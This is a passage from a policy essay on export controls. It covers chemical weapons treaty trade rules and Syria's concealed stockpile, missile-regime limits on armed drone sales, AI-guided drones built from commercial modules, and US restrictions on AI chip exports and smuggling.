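Mismatches are common and usually have innocent explanations. Rautenbach and Kumar's list of causes includes shipments that leave in December and arrive in January, different ways of reporting mixtures, and confusion over units of weight. Some governments also lack the laws they need to collect the data. As of November 2025, the OPCW counted 131 members with comprehensive legislation to carry out the treaty and 62 with partial legislation or none. A real diversion could easily be mistaken for a clerical error. Matching the data also won't reveal chemicals that a state makes secretly at home or that smugglers bring in without either government's knowledge.

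Non-parties file no reports, so the OPCW sees only the member's side of any trade with them. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the member's report is enough to establish a violation, because any sale to a non-party breaks the rules regardless of the buyer's purpose, unless the product is exempt.

### Why states joined, and why four have not

The treaty began with 87 members and had 193 in November 2025. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, and Israel signed in 1993 but has not ratified. In a decision on Schedule 3 sales, OPCW members said the trade measures had made an "effective contribution" to "promoting universal adherence", and Rautenbach and Kumar agree. But the members were judging their own organisation's rules, and the growth in membership doesn't prove them right. Many of the states that joined had no chemical weapons and little chemical industry, so they gave up almost nothing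 by joining and would have lost little trade by staying out.

States with large chemical industries provide better evidence. Before the US Senate voted on the treaty in April 1997, American chemical manufacturers warned that staying out could put about $600 million a year of their exports at risk. They lobbied for approval, and the Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. The trade rules probably helped by giving a powerful industry a reason to support disarmament. But the United States had helped to write the treaty and had already decided to destroy its stockpile.

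The same pressure has not persuaded the four remaining non-parties to join. Egypt has long refused to join while Israel stays outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Israel has pointed to threats from its neighbours. OPCW (2021) recorded no reply from North Korea to the organisation's approaches. South Sudan seems closer to joining, since OPCW (2025) lists two of its representatives as observers at the 2024 members' conference. Losing access to a short list of chemicals matters little to a government that sees its security at stake. A much harsher trade ban might work better, but it would be harder to say that a state that joined to escape the ban had consented.

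### Syria

Syria stayed outside the convention for 13 years after the Schedule 2 ban took effect, and joined only under the threat of force. In August 2013, a suspected sarin attack in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed 1,400 people, according to the Oman Observer, and the United States threatened air strikes. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that Syria agreed, under Russian and American pressure, to join the OPCW and hand over its stockpile to avert the strikes. It acceded to the convention on 14 September.

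Joining the convention led to substantial disarmament in Syria. The country gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, which left in 2014 to be destroyed abroad. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 of Syria's declared production facilities.

But Syria had not declared everything, and it kept using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017, as Asharq Al-Awsat reports. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the attacks, but Syria did neither. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, a penalty they had never imposed before, according to Newsday. Even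 then, no member demanded a challenge inspection.

The OPCW knew for years that Syria's declaration was false. Its staff had raised 26 issues with the declaration since 2014, and 19 were still open in May 2026. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now has information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved. The Director-General told members in 2025 that the former authorities had "continuously but unsuccessfully" tried to mislead his staff. His description fits the declaration, which inspectors never accepted as complete, but the government did hide weapons from them until it fell in December 2024.

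Syria's new authorities opened suspected sites, handed over boxes of documents and let inspectors interview people from the old programme. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights in July. Some material may still be unsecured, because 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before the OPCW could account for them.

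Membership still helped verification, because it obliged Syria to submit a declaration that inspectors could compare with samples and interviews. A non-party would have had no obligations to the inspectors. But joining also ended the treaty's ban on Schedule 2 sales to Syria while it still had hidden weapons. The schedules had also never covered everything Syria could use. They omit chlorine, for example, because cities worldwide use it to treat water.

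### The Australia Group and the promise of free trade

The Australia Group, a supplier group older than the treaty, restricts sales to treaty members as well as non-members. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) traces the group to a UN investigation of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war, which revealed that ingredients and equipment had come from several Western countries. Fifteen states founded the group in 1985. It now has 42 member states, plus the European Union. Russia and China are not members.

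Participants keep common lists of chemicals, equipment and biological agents, and require an export licence for everything on them. The lists include chemicals that the treaty's schedules omit, and equipment such as chemical reactors and pumps. Each government makes its own licensing decisions. When one refuses a sale, it notifies the others, which agree not to approve the same sale without consulting it first.

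Thiodiglycol is also on the group's list, so the Brazilian textile factory does need a German export licence. Germany may refuse one if it suspects the chemical will end up in a weapon, even though Brazil is a treaty member in good standing. But the group's controls don't always stop a doubtful sale. In September 2013 the German government disclosed that between 2002 and 2006 it had licensed the export to Syria of more than 100 tonnes of chemicals that can be used to make sarin. It had accepted the buyers' explanations that the chemicals were for civilian use, and said it had no sign that anyone had misused them.

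States outside the group argue that such controls break Article XI of the treaty, in which members promise not to maintain restrictions among themselves that would impede trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. Non-aligned countries made this argument when the treaty was new, and they had some reason to expect the controls to end. In August 1992, during the final negotiations, Australia announced on the group's behalf that its participants would review their controls, aiming to remove them for treaty members that fully complied. The group has since grown and lengthened its lists.

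The Australia Group replies that Article XI rules out only restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken" in the treaty. Article I forbids treaty members to help anyone make chemical weapons, so a government must be able to refuse a sale to a buyer it suspects. According to WTO's *Australia Group*, the group also maintains that its work does not hinder legitimate trade and gives exporters the confidence to sell sensitive goods at all.

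The group has the better argument on the text. Syria also shows why exporters can't treat membership as proof of compliance. But the qualification doesn't justify every refusal. A control that mainly protected an exporter's industry would still breach Article XI. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a control does this, because the group discusses individual countries and refusals in secret. Brockmann describes a perception of the group as a "secret, exclusive, cartel-like structure", and recommends that it publish more guidance and report more of its activities.

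Joining the Australia Group is also much harder than joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Every participant has to agree, and an applicant must make, export or tranship the controlled goods. Countries that only buy the goods have the most reason to complain, but they are not eligible. Only Mexico and India have joined since 2007. Other states can declare that they follow the group's rules, but they get no vote on them. Australia Group (2026) reports that Albania and Montenegro did this in 2025, the first since Kazakhstan in 2015.

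Many governments nevertheless use the group's lists. Brockmann finds that most of the states that have set up export controls since Security Council Resolution 1540 in 2004 use some version of these lists, often by copying the European Union's. But a state can use the lists without accepting the group's authority. Kazakhstan, then the only non-member that had formally promised to follow the group's rules, voted for all three resolutions on peaceful uses that China had sponsored by 2024.

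The group now worries about some treaty members more than about most non-parties. At its June 2026 meeting, participants discussed suspected weapons activity in Russia, Iran and North Korea, of which only North Korea is outside the treaty. They also called for strict export controls on chloropicrin, a Schedule 3 choking agent that Russia has allegedly used against Ukrainian troops. The treaty requires an end-use certificate from Egypt's government if an Egyptian company wants to buy chloropicrin, but it doesn't require one for a sale to Russia.

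## Export limits on missiles and armed drones

No global treaty forbids states to build missiles or armed drones. When the Australia Group's members refuse a sale, they can point to a ban on chemical weapons that nearly every state has accepted. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the supplier group for missiles and drones, have no such ban to cite, and the buyers they refuse have usually not broken any rule or agreed to forgo these weapons.

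### 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

The United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan and West Germany announced the Missile Technology Control Regime in April 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It later expanded to cover missiles that could carry chemical or biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes it as an informal, voluntary arrangement. Its 35 partner countries agree on guidelines and a list of goods, and each applies them through its own laws. The partners include Russia and Turkey. China is not a partner, but it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines.

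Category I, the most sensitive, covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, their main subsystems, and related software and technology. A simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kg. Partners apply a "strong presumption to deny" such sales, whatever their purpose, and make exceptions only on "rare occasions". They do not export factories for Category I systems. Category II includes dual-use parts and drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller load, and partners have more freedom to sell these.

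Under the MTCR guidelines, each export decision remains "the sole and sovereign judgement of the Government" concerned, and no central body can overrule a sale. NTI notes that partners tell each other about refusals so that no partner profits from another's restraint.

The regime has no inspectors either. A partner that sells a Category I system must get binding assurances from the buyer's government and take responsibility for how the buyer uses it, so any checking is between the seller and the buyer. The United States monitors how buyers use its drones, and buyers of Category I drones must consult it periodically about their use. A buyer that goes to China has no such obligation to Washington, so when the United States refuses a sale, it can also lose information about how the buyer uses its drones.

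Drones came under these rules because in 1987 they resembled missiles. Most flew one-way missions as targets or made short surveillance flights. The guidelines exempt aircraft with a pilot aboard, so a fighter jet that carries several tonnes of bombs is outside the regime while a slower drone with a smaller load is in Category I.

### Who sold armed drones to whom

The United States first used armed Predator drones in Afghanistan in 2001. For the next decade, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) uses yearly data from 1994 to 2019 to examine which countries sought armed drones and which obtained them. Before 2011, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies became significantly more likely to seek armed drones and to get them. Horowitz and colleagues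 attribute the change to China's entry into the market, which made the drones easier to get, mainly for non-democracies. States that wanted higher international status were also more likely to seek the drones, so military threats weren't the only motive.

Al Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, a repost of a 2020 essay by the same three authors, gives the underlying numbers. Eighteen countries obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of them bought from China, and nine of those eleven were not democracies when they first bought. The United States exported armed drones to one country, France. Overall, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones.

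China says that the drones it exports fall just below the Category I threshold. The weapons load usually published for its Wing Loong II is 480 kg, which is close to the threshold. But press and expert reports cited by the Congressional Research Service name China as an exporter of Category I drones.

According to RUSI, a British defence think tank, Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) all recognised that American drones performed better. They bought Chinese drones because they could get them quickly and for less money. China also imposed fewer conditions on use, whereas the American policy of 2015 required buyers to respect international humanitarian and human rights law.

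The UAE's purchases show that one supplier's refusal may achieve little. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) records that the UAE had Chinese Wing Loongs by 2015 and used its armed drones extensively in Yemen and Libya. MALE stands for "medium altitude, long endurance", the class that includes the American Reaper. The United States approved a sale of Reapers to the UAE in 2020 and paused it the next year. The UAE still wants them, but in 2022 it reportedly received 20 Bayraktar TB2s from Turkey, and by January 2025 it also had at least two of Turkey's larger Akincis.

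Turkey has since overtaken China in armed drone sales. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) counts 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States to 40 countries between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65% of them, China 26% and the United States 8%. Drone Wars UK's *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread* counts 54 states operating this class of drone in late 2026, up from 20 at the start of 2021. Of the 28 newest operators, 21 bought from Turkey.

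Unlike China, Turkey belongs to the regime. The TB2 carries only about 150 kg, so selling it is compatible with the rules. Selling the Akinci is harder to defend because its manufacturer, Baykar, advertises a payload of more than a tonne, which would put it in Category I. Baykar has also agreed to produce the Akinci jointly in Saudi Arabia. If the drone is in Category I, that agreement is hard to reconcile with the ban on exporting factories.

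These totals depend on what counts as an armed drone. The Australian Army Research Centre counts 118 countries, presumably because it includes smaller weapons. Drone Wars UK leaves out drones that destroy themselves in the attack, which are now among the most common.

### The American reinterpretations of 2020 and 2025

In March 2018 the United States proposed that partners treat slower drones as Category II. It sought agreement for more than two years, but the partners decide by consensus and some would not accept the change. On 24 July 2020, the United States announced that it would apply the change to its own exports. Drones with a top speed below 800 km/h, which include the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk, would no longer face the presumption of denial.

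Ford, the assistant secretary of state responsible, gave the official justification in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020). He argued that the 1987 threshold now covered drones that posed little danger of delivering a nuclear weapon. In his view, refusing to sell them harmed both non-proliferation and American business, because it left the market to suppliers outside the regime who were less careful about their customers. He also argued that the guidelines allowed the change, because a government may overcome a presumption with good reasons.

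Ford has a point about the wording. But a presumption no longer restricts much once a government sets it aside in advance for a whole class of drones. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could help justify relaxing them later for ballistic missiles with conventional warheads.

The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the State Department cited reliable deliveries to foreign partners and American competitiveness. An unnamed official told Reuters that the aim was to become the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". The change made it possible for Saudi Arabia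 to buy more than 100 Reapers. Al-Monitor (2025) lists the UAE and Eastern European countries among other buyers that had struggled to get the best American drones.

The earlier change had not won back the market. CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones after July 2020. Small Wars Journal (2026) counts 247 American drones in Africa and dates only 29 of them to the years after 2020. China supplied 587. The regime was evidently not the only obstacle to American sales. American drones are also expensive, and buyers must accept conditions and political scrutiny.

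The states that had been refused welcomed the reinterpretations, but these did little for the regime's legitimacy. The UAE became eligible because the United States changed its reading of the rule after competitors had taken its customers, not because the UAE had met a published standard. Under Buchanan and Keohane's test of integrity, an institution's conduct should match its stated goals, but the United States loosened its reading of a rule against spreading nuclear-capable missiles partly to protect market share. The other partners also had a complaint about legitimacy, since the United States had asked for their consent and then acted without it.

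### Whether refusal reduced the number of holders

Al Majalla's essay concludes that American restrictions put democratic allies at a disadvantage without stopping the spread of armed drones. Purchases by the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan support this. Each country wanted armed drones, failed to get American ones and bought Chinese ones instead within a few years.

Refusing to sell armed drones may still have limited how many countries have them. If the United States had sold freely from 2001, some countries would probably have had armed drones a decade earlier, and more countries might have them now. Numbers also stayed low because many governments didn't want the weapons at first. Germany agreed to buy them only in 2022, after a long public debate. Refusal explains little of the recent slowdown, from 23 new operators in 2021–2023 to 11 in the three years since. Drone Wars UK suggests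 that Baykar may be short of production capacity, that most willing buyers may already have bought, or that some are waiting to see whether cheaper one-way drones are a better purchase.

The spread of armed drones has made attacks harder to attribute. In October 2026 a drone killed two civilians in a vehicle in Niger. Niger blamed Chad, which denied it. In 2010 investigators would have had only three states to consider. Now Chad and Niger both have Turkish drones, and foreign contractors may fly such aircraft for some owners. Satellite images from 2026 show Akinci drones at a remote base in southern Egypt, and analysts disagree over whether they belong to Egypt or to Sudan's armed forces. Attribution would have been easier in both cases if armed drones had fewer owners, but no supplier could have kept the number small alone.

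Excluded governments may fairly complain that foreign suppliers decided their defence needs for them, but civilians also have an interest in these sales. Human rights groups and local media have documented serious civilian casualties from drone strikes by 11 of the 17 African states that operate this class of drone. In January 2026 a Nigerien military drone killed at least 17 civilians at a market, where people had no say in the drone's sale.

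### How supplier numbers matter

The number of possible suppliers largely determines whether denial can last. If each of *n* suppliers independently has a 10% chance of selling to a certain buyer in a given year, the probability that they all refuse and the buyer gets nothing that year is 0.9 to the power *n*.

| | Five suppliers | Twenty suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| **Denial holds for one year** | 59% | 12% |
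| **Denial holds for one year if one supplier never sells** | 66% | 14% |
| **Average number of yearly attempts until a sale** | 2.4 | 1.1 |

One supplier's firm refusal raises the chance that all suppliers refuse by seven percentage points when there are five suppliers, but by less than two when there are twenty. For twenty suppliers to match the 59% chance with five, each one's chance of selling would have to fall from 10% to about 2.6%. Even with five suppliers, the chance that all of them refuse for five years in a row is about 7%.

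Real suppliers do not decide independently. Partners in the regime warn each other about refusals, which makes a second refusal more likely. Outside the regime, a refusal can have the opposite effect, since a competitor may learn from it that a customer is available. If four suppliers never sell and the fifth always does, denial fails every time, even though the average refusal rate is 80%.

A supplier group therefore needs the most willing sellers more than it needs a large membership. But a group that decides by consensus gives each new member a veto. China applied to join the regime in 2004, and the partners did not agree to admit it. Its membership might have restrained some sales, but China could also have blocked changes to the rules, as existing partners blocked the reform the United States proposed.

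### AI guidance from commercial parts

The regime's threshold is based on a drone's range and payload, not on how it finds its target. New software can turn a drone that needs a pilot into one that chooses its own targets without changing its category. The Russian Molniya, the small drone that killed three people at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, is far below both limits.

The New York Times published its investigation of that strike on 24 August 2026. According to Meduza, the strike killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Autonomy appeals to militaries largely because jammers cannot cut off a drone that uses no radio link. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Until recently, the only large-scale use either side made of machine vision was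 to lock on to a target that an operator had already picked.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports what it treats as the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone controlled by AI. Autonomous drones may have killed people earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ukraine has also been testing systems that select their own targets in Crimea. Small private companies can build this technology. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use an autonomous drone from the firms of Yaroslav Azhnyuk, an entrepreneur who moved into drone warfare only after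 the 2022 invasion.

The computer in the Molniya, Nvidia's Jetson Orin, is sold for robots, cameras and industrial machines. A module of this size falls far below the performance thresholds in American controls on data-centre chips. Thresholds low enough to cover it would also cover many civilian products. The missile regime's "catch-all" rule for unlisted parts applies when the parts may be meant for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but the Molniya carried an ordinary explosive.

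Sanctions on Russia cover ordinary electronics, but the modules arrived through resale markets, which have far more than twenty possible suppliers. If a hundred resellers each had a 1% chance of selling to a Russian buyer, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would sell, and a buyer who failed could try again the next week. Smuggling costs hardly matter either, since tripling the price of a $300 module on the black market would add $600 to the cost of each drone.

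Because each drone needs only one module, a drone maker that loses half a shipment can still build half as many drones. Governments would do better to control the finished product, since a module loaded with trained targeting software is plainly a military good, unlike the bare computer. Such controls might stop a company from exporting the complete system, but they would not stop a state with competent programmers from making its own.

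A more general lesson from the regime is that fixed thresholds are a weakness. Ford argued that time can undermine even the wisest standard if it relies on fixed technical limits, and he preferred rules about harmful effects where possible. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* observes that one-way attack drones are becoming more like short-range missiles, and that existing export regimes cover only parts of the threat. No binding agreement deals specifically with armed drones.

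### How armed groups get drones

Some armed groups get drones from states. CNAS records that Iran has exported its Ababil and Shahed one-way drones to Hezbollah, the Houthis and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Iran is outside the regime, so the guidelines did not restrain it. In Libya, Chinese and Turkish drones have appeared at an airbase held by the Libyan National Army, which rivals the government in Tripoli. Drone Wars UK thinks contractors probably operate them because the army is not known to have the expertise.

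Large drones are difficult for a group without a sponsor to operate because they need a runway, trained crews and a steady supply of parts. The Somali group al-Shabaab seized a crashed TB2 drone in November 2024, but a wreck does not give a group the ability to fly such drones. Refusing to sell large drones to such groups therefore probably works, as long as no government decides to arm them.

Export limits do less to control cheap drones. Goxho (2026) describes how the spread of these drones to non-state actors has ended a Western advantage in fighting from a distance. In *The ungoverned sky*, a study for Australia's Lowy Institute, Paterson and Khalil (2026) find that domestic extremists are including drones in attack plots and taking ideas from the battlefield. Extremists can buy consumer drones in a shop, where no export official sees the sale.

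Transfer records show who received a drone but usually not what software it runs, so they are a poor guide to how many groups have drones that choose their own targets. A lack of hardware is unlikely to stop a group for long. The group would still need software that works reliably in combat and people who can adapt it, but a sponsor like Iran could supply both.

### The case for restricting only some systems

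Restriction may be worthwhile even if some buyers still get drones, as long as it delays them, raises their costs, leaves them with worse weapons or keeps the best systems scarce.

There is reasonably good evidence that export limits delay states that have to build the weapon themselves. India worked on its own armed drone for more than a decade and ended the project in January 2024. That October it signed a contract for 31 American drones, with deliveries expected in 2029. Indonesia cancelled its national drone in 2022 after at least seven years, though it already had Chinese drones by then. The regime has had more success with ballistic missiles, which have fewer sellers. Analysts often credit it with helping to end the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egyptian and Iraqi support in the 1980s.

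Export refusals also left some buyers with worse weapons. Jordan was so unhappy with its six Chinese CH-4Bs that it put them up for sale. Iraq received at least four CH-4s in 2015, but after crashes and maintenance problems, only one was reportedly still working by 2019. Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025), an Indian study of Chinese exports, also says that China's armed drones are not the best available, although they have outsold American ones. But a poor drone can still kill people who have no air defences, and the quality gap shrank once Turkey began selling armed drones.

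The argument from cost is the weakest, because the Chinese drones were cheaper than the American ones they replaced. Buyers that the United States refused therefore saved money, at least at the time of purchase.

The strongest reason for selective restriction is that it keeps the most capable systems scarce. The Congressional Research Service lists Britain, France, Germany and Italy as recipients of American Category I drones, and all four are partners in the regime. The United States has withheld large drones from Ukraine because it feared Russia would capture the technology. Scarcity matters more for advanced systems than for common ones. Al Majalla's essay points out that drones of the Reaper's generation are slow and easy to shoot down, which limits their use against a strong military. Drones that could defend themselves or overwhelm air defences in a swarm would be more useful against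 one, and fewer countries can make them, so each refusal to sell them has more effect.

The regime may also have influenced sellers outside it. Ford calls it the de facto global standard for missiles, and China claimed that its export drones stayed under the limit. If the limit led a competitor to sell somewhat smaller drones, that was a modest achievement, but it required no inspections or treaty.

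American policy in 2026 has been partly selective. *BIS Eases Export Control Requirements for Certain Commercial Drones*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, explains that a January rule made it easier to export less sensitive civilian drones to allies and partners, but kept stricter limits on military-grade drones and those that carry heavy loads over long distances. In August, another rule eased some of the military controls too. Steptoe, another law firm, says this was partly because buyers could now get some of the formerly sensitive items anywhere in the world.

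## United States controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has used its export laws to keep the best AI chips from China, partly to hold back Chinese military AI. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, so whoever controls their supply can considerably limit a rival's ability to train one. A drone, however, can choose its targets with one small computer. The United States imposed these controls without a treaty or supplier group, and they have also affected many friendly countries.

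### Chokepoints in design, manufacture and equipment

A few companies dominate each difficult step in making advanced AI chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Two South Korean companies and one American company supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in this chain have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

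Only part of the AI chip supply chain is in the United States. The United States reaches the rest through its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. If a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC, TSMC needs a licence from Washington before it can deliver, because its factory uses American machines, even though no American company is a party to the order. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands also restricted their own exports of chipmaking machines at American urging, so the controls on these machines depend partly on allied consent.

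A chip factory may not know who its real customer is. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) notes that TSMC came under investigation for its role in making chips for Huawei, now Nvidia's main rival in China. American rules now require chip factories to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. A November 2026 rule reduces the ways they can show this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

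### What China may buy

When the Commerce Department announced the controls in October 2022, it said China could use advanced chips to build weapons, to plan and decide faster in war, to improve autonomous military systems and to abuse human rights. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added offensive cyber operations to the list. But the controls apply to nearly all Chinese buyers, civilian or military, because a chip sold to a Chinese internet company could end up in an army data centre without any American knowing.

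The first rule covered powerful chips that could exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions with slower connections. In October 2023 the government dropped the connection test and relied on total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. One of the new limits was 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. China's drone makers had similarly advertised payloads just under 500 kg. The 2023 update also required licences for selling chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

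China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), before the United States imposed a licence requirement on them in April 2025. The United States eased its position in July, but by then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying H20s, and it later restricted imports. Since 15 January 2026, the United States has considered sales to China of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance, case by case instead of presuming to refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include enough supply for American buyers, independent testing in the United States, and checks on who uses the chips remotely. In April 2026, Epoch AI was uncertain how many chips had been sold to China as a result of the change.

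Some of these changes had more to do with bargaining than with danger. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their majority-owned subsidiaries. In November it suspended this rule for a year in exchange for China suspending its new rare-earth controls, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. When President Trump announced the H200 sales in December, he said the government would take 25% of the proceeds. A control is harder to defend as a military necessity after a government has traded it for minerals or a share of the revenue than after it has honestly reassessed the risk.

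### The diffusion rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule meant to govern where the world's AI chips went. It sorted countries into three groups.

| | Members | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Exempt allies** | 18, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | None |
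| **Middle group** | Most other countries, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India, Brazil and Nigeria | About 50,000 per country from 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
| **Countries under US arms embargoes, and Macau** | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | Near-total denial |

The rule had large exceptions. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the national cap, which spared most universities and hospitals. A middle-group government could double its cap to 100,000 chips by aligning its export controls and security rules with those of the United States. A middle-group company that met American security standards could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. Companies based in the United States or an exempt ally had the best terms. Once approved, each could place up to 7% of its worldwide capacity in any single middle-group country.

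*Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, lists standards for cybersecurity, ownership, staff and supply chains that approved companies would have had to meet. Foreign buyers would thus have let American officials examine some of their affairs in return for chips. This is the nearest the chip controls have come to the nuclear treaty's exchange of access for inspection, although the United States set the terms alone.

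Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members fell in the middle group, including Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, points out that the group also included every state that had joined the EU since 2004. The cap did not vary with population, so Malta could have about one chip for every 11 people and India one for every 29,000.

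Poland's reaction is the most revealing, because the cap would have barely constrained it at first. Its deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, expected Poland to use less than 10% of its limit in 2025. CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland's long-term tech planning* reports that he objected to the uncertainty caused by "arbitrary" American decisions. President Andrzej Duda complained, in a translation by Small Wars Journal, that Poland had ended up in the "second basket" of countries. Poland is a NATO member that hosts American troops, and its government wanted to make it a centre for AI, so pride and self-interest both played a part. But because Poland expected to stay so far below the limit, its government was plainly objecting to the ranking as well.

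PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* reports that the Polish embassy asked Washington why Poland was not exempt. The White House had said only that exempt jurisdictions protected technology well and had technology sectors aligned with American interests. It had not published criteria by which other countries could become exempt. According to the Polish government's reply to a question in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, American officials suggested that they might review Poland's position but gave no details. Poland also lacked the leverage of exempt allies such as the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies held chokepoints in the chip supply chain and were needed for the controls to work.

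The EU objected that the rule divided its member states. A company in Germany could have bought chips without limit, while one in Poland could not, although the two countries share a single market. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), member states complained that the rule put this market and the common European approach to AI at risk. Two members of the European Commission called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) objected to the unequal treatment of NATO allies.

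The rule did badly on consent and voice by Buchanan and Keohane's standards, since democracies that respect rights learned their rank only when the United States published it. The White House said it had consulted foreign partners for ten months, but this evidently did not give Poland a reason it could understand. The rule is easier to defend on the fairness of its result. Its exceptions covered most civilian orders, and some limit on large shipments had a real security purpose because chips had already reached China through third countries. But that purpose is a much better reason to check suspicious buyers than to set a quota for Austria.

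The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the administration promised a replacement but did not say when it would come. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster cites protests from industry and allies. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, had lobbied hard against the rule. It is hard to tell how much the allies' complaints mattered by themselves, but the American government did cite them in arguing against the rule.

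What followed was not clearly fairer than the diffusion rule, which at least had published quotas and a public count of the chips licensed to each country. Without the rule, governments negotiated with Washington one at a time, and the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia announced large chip deals in the same week as the withdrawal. Under the rule of 19 November 2026, which formally repealed most of the old one, buyers in five more countries (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) need licences for advanced chips because of the risk that the chips will be passed on. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the sale. An American company may therefore be able to equip a data centre in São Paulo without the licence that a Brazilian competitor would need.

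### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have supplied China with many AI chips, but the number is uncertain by more than a factor of five. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the chips smuggled through 2025 had the computing power of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. Those shares imply that China had roughly 9% of the world's AI computing power, including smuggled chips.

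Epoch AI based its figure on two estimates. The first counts chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted from legitimate channels, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles. Their medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about what investigators missed. Epoch AI considers that anywhere from 10% to 80% of diversion may have been detected.

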